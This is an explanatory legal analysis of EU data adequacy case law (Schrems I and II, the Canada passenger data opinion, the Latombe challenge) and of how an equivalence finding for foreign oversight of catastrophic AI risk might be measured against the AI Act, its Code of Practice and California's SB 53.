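# Data adequacy, AI safety equivalence and the role of fundamental rights

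## What adequacy and equivalence findings are, and the question they raise for AI

An equivalence finding is an official finding that a foreign regime achieves what the home regime requires, so the home regime relies on it. The best known of the European Union's many equivalence findings is the adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further safeguards. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's highest court struck down adequacy decisions about the United States, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. No government has yet made a comparable finding about another country's oversight of catastrophic risks from AI. If one did, it is far from clear that courts would review the finding in the same way, or that it would last.

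### Why a state relies on foreign rules

A state that regulates something has to decide how to treat foreigners who live under different rules. It can make them follow its own rules in full, which keeps the protection but raises costs and shuts some of them out. Or it can let them in regardless, which weakens the protection. Spatti (2026), in *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law*, presents equivalence as an alternative to both. Officials compare what the foreign and home rules achieve, and accept the foreign rules if the results are close enough.

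In January 2026, for example, the European Commission published an adequacy decision for Brazil under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. A company in Lisbon can now send customer records to São Paulo much as it would send them to Madrid because, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, such transfers count as transmissions inside the EU. Without the decision, the company would need another legal tool for each flow, such as a contract with standard data protection clauses.

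The EU makes similar findings about foreign financial rules. In January 2025, the European Commission adopted a time-limited decision that the United Kingdom's rules for central counterparties were equivalent to the EU's. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and covers the loss if either fails, so a badly run one can spread a crisis. For the Commission to find foreign rules equivalent, they must be legally binding, competent authorities must supervise firms effectively, and the rules must achieve the same results as the EU's own. An equivalence finding reduces the overlap between the two sets of requirements for firms on both sides.

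The EU makes these findings unilaterally, continues to monitor the foreign country and can withdraw them. This distinguishes them, in Spatti's account, from mutual recognition, in which states accept each other's differing rules without further checks. She identifies the same kind of finding in EU law on food imports, plant health and aircraft emissions. Relying on foreign rules is therefore not unique to privacy law, though privacy is unusual because of the higher-ranking law that governs the finding.

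### The Commission, the courts and the Charter

The highest layer of EU law is primary law, which includes the treaties that the member states signed and the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. According to a European Parliament summary, the Charter has had the same legal value as the treaties since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect on 1 December 2009. The next layer is ordinary legislation, which is normally passed jointly by the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. The GDPR and the EU's AI Act are both ordinary legislation. Below them are the decisions that the Commission takes under powers in those laws, including adequacy decisions.

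The layers matter because a lower rule that conflicts with a higher one is invalid, and because the upper layer is much harder to change. The Parliament and the Council can amend the GDPR through ordinary legislation, but they cannot amend the Charter that way. If a Commission finding had only an ordinary law above it, the legislature could change the requirements for that finding by amending the law, whereas the Charter limits the legislature as well.

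Before the Commission adopts an adequacy decision, it obtains an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and approval from representatives of the EU countries. Afterwards, the Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to change or withdraw the decision, but only on the ground that the Commission exceeded its powers under the GDPR. In practice, the Commission then decides whether to keep the decision, unless a court intervenes.

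The EU has two courts, both in Luxembourg. The General Court is the first to hear an action for annulment, in which a person or company asks the EU courts directly to strike down an EU act. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court. It also answers preliminary references, which are questions from national courts, including whether an EU act is valid. It struck down two US findings, both after preliminary references. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, instead brought an action for annulment against the present US finding, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023. He lost in the General Court on 3 September 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) gives notice of his appeal. The Court of Justice had still not ruled in mid-November 2026, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved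 by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

Three short articles of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) matter most in these cases.

- **Article 7 (private life).** This article entitles each person to respect for their home, their communications, and their private and family life. Phone calls and messages fall within it as much as what happens behind the front door.
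- **Article 8 (data protection).** Everyone has the right to the protection of their personal data, which others may process only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on some other legitimate basis in law. People can see the data that others have collected about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must check that everyone follows the rules.
- **Article 47 (effective remedy).** Anyone whose rights under EU law suffer a violation has the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal. The tribunal must be independent and impartial, and must give a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time.

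The Charter does not bind the United States or Brazil. Under Article 51, it applies to the EU's own institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The Commission is an EU institution, so when it declares a foreign country safe for Europeans' data, that declaration must comply with the Charter. A complainant in Vienna cannot sue a foreign intelligence service under Article 7, but can argue that the Commission breached Article 7 by declaring data safe in the country where that service operates.

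The argument has succeeded twice at the Court of Justice, which struck down the first US finding, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The law firm WilmerHale sets out this history for its business clients in *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the third arrangement, Duball reports, and Schrems's lawyers have been drafting a new challenge to it. Two annulments are a small sample, and both involve the same country and the same complainant, but the Commission very much wanted to keep both decisions.

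### Catastrophic AI risk, and a finding nobody has made

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an advanced AI model contributes to mass death or comparable harm, for example through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the text of California's frontier AI statute. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control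 of its developer or user. The statute covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, groups catastrophic and existential risks together (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). It defines them by consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival, which is a much higher threshold than 50 casualties. Two governments that disagree about what counts as a catastrophe would struggle to agree that their ways of preventing one are equivalent.

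An AI safety equivalence finding would be a decision that a foreign country's oversight of catastrophic AI risk is equivalent to the home regime's. Suppose EU law requires a developer to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and a foreign agency already supervises such checks under its own law. With a finding in place, the EU would rely on the foreign agency's oversight instead of repeating the work. This would save time for the developer and for the EU's scarce experts. It would also create a new risk for the EU, because a dangerous model that a lax foreign regulator misses can do harm in Europe as easily as anywhere else.

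No adequacy or equivalence finding exists for AI. The AI Act does have a provision on foreign bodies that assess whether products conform to its rules, which the European Commission's *Article 39* places in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The provision covers the testing bodies, not whether a whole foreign regime is good enough. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements under which governments would accept each other's AI certifications, alongside data adequacy, but this is not law.

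The closest parallel in force for AI is within the United States. California, New York and Illinois have each authorised a state agency to recognise federal AI rules that are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). A developer can then choose to meet the state requirement by following the federal rule. In California and New York this covers only the reporting of serious safety incidents, while Illinois extends it to developers' risk management frameworks and independent audits. The mechanism looks much like an equivalence finding, but it applies to federal rules rather than another country's, and Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law for the states to recognise.

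Other countries may also have little in place yet for a government to recognise. Qiao and her colleagues reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. They found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of the countries. Evaluation and verification are what another government would have to trust. The researchers warn against reading the results as a ranking, and a search of public documents will miss anything governments do not make public.

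### Two predictions

The history of adequacy decisions suggests that if a government made an AI safety equivalence finding anyway, courts would constrain it less than they constrain adequacy decisions, and its success or failure would depend on politics.

The prediction about courts rests on the Charter. An adequacy decision has a fundamental-rights basis, meaning a duty in primary law that the finding must satisfy and that affected people can invoke in court. That gives judges a reason for strict review, in which they check for themselves whether the foreign country passes the legal test and leave the Commission little discretion. The Charter has no article on AI, and none that protects people against dangerous models in the way Article 8 protects personal data. Without such an article, the reasoning goes, judges would apply manifest-error review and intervene only if the authority's assessment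 was plainly wrong, badly reasoned or procedurally flawed. This is an inference, and someone could try to challenge it by relying on the Charter's protection of life (Article 2) or its call for a high level of human health protection (Article 35).

Comparing fields gives the prediction some support. Spatti observes that the Commission has less discretion over data than over finance, "likely because fundamental rights are at stake". She also traces this narrower discretion to the GDPR itself, which gives the Commission more detailed criteria for judging a foreign country than it used to have. If those criteria explain much of the narrowing, a carefully drafted AI statute might limit the Commission's discretion even with no special right behind it, and the prediction would be too pessimistic.

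The political prediction is that governments' wishes would mainly determine whether an AI safety equivalence finding was granted, kept or withdrawn. In finance, for example, the Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse in 2019 during a dispute over a wider agreement with Switzerland, which looked to many like retaliation. The temptation to use findings this way could be stronger with AI, because only a few countries are home to the companies that build the most capable models, and the EU negotiates with those countries over many other things.

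The two predictions are distinct, because politics can matter even where judges are demanding. Adequacy decisions about the United States have faced strict judicial review and also depended heavily on politics. The Court struck down Safe Harbor and then its 2016 replacement, Privacy Shield, and each time the Commission adopted a new arrangement, most recently the Data Privacy Framework. Spatti has no doubt that economic considerations influenced the US decisions. The General Court ruled in the framework's favour, but *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls it "politically fragile" because it remained exposed to changes in Washington. One such change followed when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. In July 2026 the European Data Protection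 Board asked the Commission to re-examine the framework.

A finding could also escape close review and still last for decades because it is technical, useful and of little interest to most people. Spatti notes that the Commission has rarely withdrawn financial equivalence, though it is free to do so. Legislators can also reduce the role of politics in advance. For example, the California statute requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to revoke its recognition of a federal rule that no longer meets the conditions, regardless of what the governor prefers.

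Both predictions could hold for an AI safety equivalence finding if a loosely worded law left the Commission free to recognise a foreign regime as part of a trade deal and nobody could challenge the decision in court. Both could also fail, but more things would have to go right: the law would have to set exact criteria, judges would have to read the right to life as requiring a real check, and the two governments' technical agencies would have to keep working through changes of leadership.

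## How Charter rights set the test for foreign data protection

The Commission approved Safe Harbor in 2000 under Directive 95/46, the law that preceded the GDPR. The directive allowed transfers to countries that ensured an "adequate" level of protection, but it did not define "adequate", which could have meant only "good enough for business". In *Schrems* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union used the Charter to give the word a much stricter meaning.

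After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies, Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. An Irish court then referred questions to the Court of Justice.

### From "adequate" to "essentially equivalent"

The judges started with the wording of the directive, which required a foreign country to "ensure" protection of people's private lives and basic rights through its domestic law or international commitments. They read this rule on foreign transfers as implementing the right to data protection in Article 8(1) of the Charter, and concluded that its purpose was to keep the level of protection high after data left the EU.

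A low standard would defeat that purpose, because a company could avoid EU law by sending its files to a server abroad and processing them there. The Court therefore required protection "essentially equivalent" to what the directive, read in the light of the Charter, guaranteed inside the EU. Foreign protection need not be identical to the EU's, but it must match it in substance and work in practice. The foreign country can choose its own methods. For example, the Court did not object in principle to American companies certifying their own compliance, as they did under Safe Harbor, as long as somebody reliably caught and punished those that broke the rules.

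The test also requires the Commission to examine a country's rules, and how they operate in practice, before approving it. Because foreign law can change, the Commission must then check that its approval is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence casts doubt on it. After the US Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission raised such doubts in 2026, a Commission official said the situation was under "ongoing assessment", Duball reports. Judges must review adequacy decisions strictly and take account of later events.

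The Court thus uses the Charter in two ways, as the reason to read "adequate" strictly and as part of the standard itself. This makes the test hard for legislators to weaken. The Parliament and the Council put the phrase "essentially equivalent" in the GDPR's preamble and could replace it with a softer one. But the Court could then read the new phrase through Article 8, as it did with "adequate", or strike the provision down if its wording left no room for that reading. This is an inference from the Charter's rank above EU legislation, as nobody has tried such a change.

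### Why Safe Harbor failed

Safe Harbor bound only the American companies that signed up to it, not US public authorities. Where American law conflicted with its privacy principles, the companies had to obey American law. National security therefore took priority over the principles without any limit.

A security exception does not by itself rule out adequacy, since European countries have such exceptions too. The Commission's decision was flawed because it contained no finding about any US rules that limited state access to data, or about any legal protection for people whose data the state had accessed. The decision described the powers of the Federal Trade Commission, but that agency dealt with commercial disputes and could not rule on whether an intelligence agency had acted lawfully.

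The Commission's own review after the Snowden disclosures also provided evidence against its decision. It found that US authorities could access Europeans' data and use it beyond what was strictly necessary and proportionate for national security, and that Europeans had no administrative or judicial means of seeing, correcting or erasing that data. The Commission nevertheless kept Safe Harbor in force while it tried to negotiate improvements.

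The Court struck down Safe Harbor on a fairly narrow formal ground. The Commission had to find, with reasons, that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its law or its international commitments, and it had not said so. The Court therefore saw no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles. Other parts of the judgment made it much harder for the Commission to save its next decision by writing a fuller one, as it might have hoped to do if this had been the only ground.

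### The essence of a right

Most Charter rights have limits. For example, police can search a home even though Article 7 protects it. Under Article 52(1), any such limit must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and genuinely serves a recognised public interest or the rights of others.

A proportionality test weighs the intrusion on a right against the threat the law addresses. A more serious threat can justify a greater intrusion, and judges can disagree about where the balance lies. The essence of a right is its core, and if a court finds that a law compromises it, no public interest can justify the law.

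In Schrems I, the Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law giving people no legal means to see the data held about them, or to have it corrected or erased, fails to respect the essence of the right to an effective remedy in Article 47. On this reasoning, proof that the surveillance had prevented several terrorist attacks would not have changed the result.

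The Court had distinguished the content of communications from records about them a year earlier, in Digital Rights Ireland. There it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Because the law did not cover what people said or wrote, the Court found the essence of privacy intact and annulled the law as disproportionate instead. A complete set of such records can still reveal a great deal about somebody's life.

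Azoulai and van Der Sluis (2016), in *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust*, object that the essence finding spared the Court from balancing privacy against security. The judges also didn't have to establish in detail how US surveillance worked, which would have been difficult. They could rely on the Commission's reports and the Irish court's findings, both of which drew on the Snowden disclosures. American officials complained that the Court's adviser had used out-of-date information. This is a weakness of the doctrine, because it leaves no room for argument once a court has found "generalised access", and much then depends on whether that description is accurate.

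### What was wrong with Privacy Shield

The Commission wrote a much fuller decision for Privacy Shield, the replacement adopted in 2016. It examined US surveillance law at length and concluded that American agencies would interfere with Europeans' rights only as far as strictly necessary, and that people had effective legal protection. In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether those conclusions were correct.

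The Court first had to decide whether EU data law applied when a foreign security agency might read the transferred data. It held that the GDPR applied because the transfer was a commercial one between two companies, and an agency's possible later access did not change that. The GDPR itself requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security laws. The Court also decided that those laws should be compared with the GDPR, read in the light of the Charter. It did not use the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that the EU has not joined, or the member states' constitutions as the standard.

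The judges then examined two legal bases for American surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covered surveillance targeting non-Americans outside the United States. Each year, a special court approved whole programmes under it, based on certifications from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, but did not check whether the agencies had properly targeted particular individuals. Executive Order 12333 covered other foreign intelligence work, including access to data on its way to the United States.

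Under the Charter, a law that permits an intrusion must itself define how far the intrusion can go, with clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse. The Court of Justice found that section 702 set no limits on the power to run surveillance programmes and gave no guarantees to the foreigners they might target. A presidential directive, PPD-28, did bind the agencies, but it let them collect some data in bulk. Under the executive order, they could do this while the data was in transit, without any judicial review. The US government also acknowledged to the Court that PPD-28 gave people no rights they could enforce against it in court. The Court concluded that neither section 702 nor the executive order kept surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

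This finding concerned proportionality. The judges said they did not need to decide first whether the surveillance laws met the other conditions in Article 52(1), which include respect for the essence of the rights. They therefore ruled against the programmes without repeating their most drastic conclusion from Schrems I.

The Court returned to the essence of a right when it considered remedies. The Commission had acknowledged that people had no redress under some of the legal bases for surveillance, including the executive order. To fill the gap, it relied on an Ombudsperson, a senior official in the US State Department who would look into complaints from Europeans. The Court asked whether the Ombudsperson could stand in for the tribunal that Article 47 requires.

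The Ombudsperson fell well short of the Charter's requirements. The official reported to the Secretary of State, who also made the appointment. The Commission's decision mentioned no special protection against dismissal and did not show that the Ombudsperson could give the intelligence services binding orders. The US government had promised that the services would correct any violations the Ombudsperson found, but this was a political commitment that complainants could not enforce.

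The holding on remedies follows more directly from the text of the Charter than the holding on surveillance. An official inside a foreign ministry who cannot bind the agencies is plainly not an independent tribunal. A different panel of judges could more easily have reached a different answer on whether the surveillance was "strictly necessary".

### Why nobody can bargain away independent oversight

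Article 8(3) of the Charter requires an independent data protection authority, as does Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties. The Court has repeatedly called the independent authority an essential component of data protection, because a regulator that takes instructions from the government or companies it supervises is less likely to find that they broke the rules.

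The requirement was one reason the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's Safe Harbor decision. The decision let national data protection authorities suspend transfers only under restrictive conditions, and the Court held that the Commission had no power to restrict them in this way. An adequacy decision binds the authorities until the Court strikes it down, but they must remain free to examine a complaint that the foreign country's protection is inadequate. People have a right under Article 8 to bring such complaints.

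The requirement that an independent authority check compliance is in primary law, so the Parliament and the Council cannot remove it by amending the GDPR. They could reorganise the existing authorities or change their powers, but an independent authority would still have to check compliance. Removing the requirement would mean amending the treaties and the Charter, and every member state would have to ratify the change.

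A trade agreement cannot remove the requirement that a foreign data protection regulator be independent. Agreements the EU concludes with other countries become part of EU law, but they rank below the EU treaties and the Charter and must be compatible with both. If EU negotiators accepted a regulator under political control in return for lower tariffs, the Court of Justice could therefore find the agreement unlawful. A rule that foreign AI regulators must be independent would not have this protection unless the Court derived it from another Charter right.

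### A treaty with Canada meets the same test

The Court has applied this reasoning to a draft treaty that the EU and Canada signed in 2014 on passenger name records, the information that airlines hold about bookings. Airlines would send the records to the Canadian authorities, who would use them to look for terrorists and serious criminals. One article deemed the Canadian authority to provide adequate protection so long as it followed the agreement, so the treaty amounted to an adequacy decision.

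The European Parliament asked the Court for an opinion before the EU concluded the agreement. The EU treaties provide for this procedure because annulling an international agreement after it takes effect would cause serious trouble with the other country. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) describes the opinion as the Court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement was compatible with the Charter.

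The Commission, the Council and the member states that submitted observations all argued that the treaty complied with the Charter. They also had some evidence that the passenger data was useful. About 28 million passengers flew between the EU and Canada in the year to March 2015, and Canada credited their records with 178 arrests and with starting or advancing 169 terrorism investigations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found in *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) that the EU could not conclude its agreement with Canada on airline passenger data as it stood. The agreement did not rule out the transfer of sensitive data. It let Canada keep records on passengers after they had left the country, even without objective evidence that they posed a risk. It also did not require a court or independent body to approve uses beyond routine border and security checks in advance,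 which the Court considered necessary except in urgent cases. Passengers had no right to be individually notified of such uses.

The Court also applied the essential equivalence test to countries that receive the data from Canada. The draft agreement let the Canadian authority decide whether those countries protected data well enough. The Court instead required each country to have either a similar agreement with the EU or a Commission adequacy decision. Otherwise, data could reach a country with weak protection by going through Canada.

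The oversight clause allowed supervision either by an "independent public authority" or by a body "created by administrative means" that acted impartially and had a proven record of autonomy. The negotiators included the second option because Canadian law gave foreigners living abroad no right of access to their data, and someone had to handle their requests. The Court accepted the first option but rejected the second because the wording seemed to permit a body that took instructions from a higher authority. Article 8(3) does not allow this, even if the body has a proven record of autonomy.

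Some of the governments had also argued that the agreement was mainly about security and only secondarily about data protection. The Court held that it pursued both aims, so its security purpose did not take it outside data protection law, and the EU had to conclude it under both Article 16 TFEU, on data protection, and the treaty article on police cooperation.

### How far the Charter decides the result

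The Charter left the judges with choices to make, even in the Canadian case. They allowed Canada to keep data for five years on passengers who might pose a risk, although the previous agreement had allowed only three and a half. Article 8 does not specify how long data may be kept. The judges accepted the Council's and the Commission's explanation that investigations into terrorism and organised crime take time.

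The General Court's dismissal of Latombe's case in 2025 is stronger evidence, because the judges applied essential equivalence to the United States and upheld the finding. SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* reports that they held that EU law requires a court to review bulk collection afterwards, but does not require an independent authority to approve it in advance. They found that the Data Protection Review Court, which the United States created to hear complaints about surveillance, met that requirement. They also accepted American rules on automated decisions in areas such as home loans and employment as essentially equivalent, although those rules are a patchwork and the GDPR has a general rule.

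The two outcomes are not contradictory, because American law had changed since Schrems II. But it is not obvious why Canada needed advance approval for some uses of passenger data while the United States needed only later review for bulk collection. One can distinguish the cases, since using a stored record about a known passenger is different from collecting signals intelligence. However, the phrase "essentially equivalent" does not settle the question, which is one of the issues in Latombe's appeal. Even the more definite requirement of an independent tribunal is open to argument, since he also disputes the independence of the Data Protection Review Court.

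In Schrems I, the Court of Justice also chose to insist on equivalence at once, without delaying the effect of its judgment. Azoulai and van Der Sluis compare the case with a 1974 ruling of the German constitutional court, which wanted the European Community to protect rights in a way essentially comparable to the German constitution. A court that takes this approach can also give the other legal system time to improve.

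Azoulai and van Der Sluis raise a more basic objection when they ask, "essentially equivalent to what exactly?" Directive 95/46 did not apply to state security or defence, so the Court was measuring American intelligence agencies against a law that did not govern European ones. The Snowden documents had also revealed mass surveillance by Britain, then a member state. They argue that the Court may have demanded something of foreign countries that it could not demand of the EU's own members.

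The treaties support part of this criticism. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. In Schrems II, the Court of Justice held that this rule concerns only member states, so the United States could not benefit from it. Data can also move from one member state to another, such as from Austria to France, without anyone first having to certify the receiving state's intelligence services.

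One reply is that the Charter binds the Commission, not the United States. If the United States fails the test, it breaks no EU law and only goes without an official EU statement that data is safe there. Azoulai and van Der Sluis themselves partly defend the Court. They say that accepting the practices reported in the case would have undermined the EU's idea of the rule of law and encouraged national courts to protect rights on their own, weakening the primacy of EU law.

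The other reply is that member states do lose cases under the same Charter rights. Belgium's laws on storing communications data have been struck down twice, after Court of Justice judgments in 2014 and 2020 (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*). A third Belgian law, from 2022, is now before the Court. In September 2026, the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed that it find several of the rules incompatible with EU law. He considered that Belgium had authorised the storage of a very broad set of data and had gone beyond what was necessary, according to the summary of his opinion in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

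This answers the charge of a double standard only in part. The Belgian cases concern data that companies must store, not surveillance by intelligence services themselves. Belgium has also kept passing new laws, much as the Commission has kept adopting new US decisions. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, complain that the latest law's supposedly targeted storage covers almost the whole country, and that Belgium's constitutional court upheld that part in 2024.

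The EU's own standard may also soon loosen. Szpunar would allow countries to store everyone's traffic and location data, under strict conditions, if technical barriers stopped anyone from combining the different categories into a picture of a person's private life. His opinion does not bind the judges, but if they adopt it, foreign governments could reasonably argue that the same kind of storage should no longer count against them, because essential equivalence is judged against what the EU requires of itself.

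## What an AI safety equivalence finding would be measured against

Officials who compare a foreign data protection law with the EU's use the GDPR and the Charter as their standard. For catastrophic AI risk, they would use the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, and a voluntary code of practice that supplies most of the detail. Much of the Act concerns narrower uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The part on the most capable models is short and leaves open several questions that a comparison would depend on.

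### The Act's two treaty bases

The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power, so each EU law cites the treaty articles it relies on. The AI Act cites two. Article 114 TFEU allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely in the EU's internal market. Article 16 TFEU allows them to make rules on personal data.

Nearly all of the Act rests on Article 114. Under Recital 3 (recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's binding text), Article 16 is the basis only for limits on how the police use AI to identify people remotely by their physical features, to categorise them by those features, or to assess the risk that individuals pose. The rules on general-purpose models rest on Article 114. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites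 only that article as its treaty basis.

The Charter can affect how a law is interpreted even if that law has an internal market basis. Directive 95/46, the law behind Schrems I, was an internal market measure, and the Court of Justice interpreted it in light of Article 8 of the Charter, which also concerns data protection. For dangerous AI models, the Court would have to start from a more general right, such as the right to life.

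### Systemic risk and the duties of Article 55

The Act calls large-scale danger systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it.

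A model that helped somebody release a pathogen would fit this definition, and one that discriminated against women in thousands of products built on it might too. A foreign government could oversee catastrophic risk well and ignore discrimination, so the EU would have to decide whether a finding could cover catastrophic risk alone. If the law required equivalence with the Act's rules on systemic risk, a country would have to match those rules for both kinds of harm.

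The EU and California also define dangerous models differently. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can have systemic risk because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate other models based on criteria such as their test results, their number of users and the tools they can use. California's training-compute threshold is ten times higher. If the EU accepted California's law as equivalent for every model with systemic risk, models between the two thresholds could escape oversight in both places.

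Developers of models with systemic risk have had extra duties since 2 August 2025, under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four:

- testing the model, including with deliberate attacks, to find systemic risks and reduce them
- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks
- monitoring, reporting and dealing with serious incidents
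- keeping an adequate level of cybersecurity

The second duty covers systemic risks "at Union level", which creates a difficulty for any foreign substitute because a foreign regulator answers to its own public. This hardly matters for pandemic risk, since a pathogen that threatens the United States also threatens the EU, but an American regulator has little reason to test whether a model behaves worse in Hungarian.

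Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice or, once they exist, harmonised European standards, which give a formal presumption of conformity. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, developers who use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

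### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) goes through the chapter's measures one by one. A company that signs up writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. For each model, the company identifies the risks, works out scenarios in which they could occur, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It also gives independent outside evaluators free access to the model.

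The company then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and start the assessment again.

An appendix to the chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the large-scale, strategic distortion of what people believe or do. The first three are close to those in California's statute, which has no counterpart to the fourth.

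The Code is less strict about risks to fundamental rights. It requires signatories to look for further risks to the interests in the Act's definition, including fundamental rights, and gives examples such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. A company must take the four named risks through the whole process in every case, but it must do so for a further risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic for its own model. The Code is therefore strictest about the dangers that matter most for an AI safety equivalence finding, and it treats them as hazards to control, without tying them to anyone's rights.

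The Code is a better basis for comparison than Article 55 alone, because it has steps that an official can check against foreign law. However, signatories set their own risk tiers and criteria for what risk is acceptable. An official could check that a foreign country makes its developers set such criteria, but would have no EU figure for judging whether the criteria were strict enough. Azoulai and van Der Sluis asked the Court what foreign data protection must be equivalent to, and that question is harder to answer for AI safety.

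The result also depends on whether the official compares the foreign law with the AI Act or with the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison by Gomez and colleagues of California's incident rules with the AI Act. They found that "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the two terms on which the Californian duties depend, have no direct counterpart in the EU regime. That is right for the two statutes, but much less so if the Californian text is compared with the Code. They also found that the incident rules lack a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, a duty to report near misses, and a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. A foreign country can lack any of these rules and still be equivalent if the home regime lacks it too.

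### What the AI Act and California already recognise

The AI Act directly binds anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they are established in the EU, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Nothing in the Act allows the Commission to rely on a foreign government's supervision of foreign developers.

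Article 39, on foreign testing bodies, seems to come closest, but it could not cover general-purpose models. A foreign body can do the work of the EU's own approved bodies if its country has an agreement with the EU. The body must also meet the EU's requirements for such organisations or, in the words of the European Commission's version as amended in July 2026, "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Even with an agreement, these bodies would carry out conformity assessment, which the Act defines as checking the requirements for high-risk AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models deal with the AI Office and do not go through a certifier.

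Article 2(4) contains a test that looks more like data adequacy. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with the EU on policing or justice, provided their country offers adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. The test concerns how those authorities treat individuals, not how their government supervises developers.

The Omnibus also added an equivalence test, but it compares one EU law with another. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can lift specific duties for AI in products such as medical devices where another EU product law gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. A drafter could adapt that wording for foreign regimes, but none of the regulation's 47 recitals proposes this.

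A foreign developer could still get some credit for work done under its own country's law. An American developer, for example, could submit its US test results to the Commission as part of its "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission would then be judging one company's evidence about one model, and could ask for more the next time.

California's SB 53 goes further, but only on the recognition of federal rules for incident reporting. The federal law, regulation or guidance document must match the state's requirements and also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California. A developer that wants to use the federal rules must declare this to the Office of Emergency Services.

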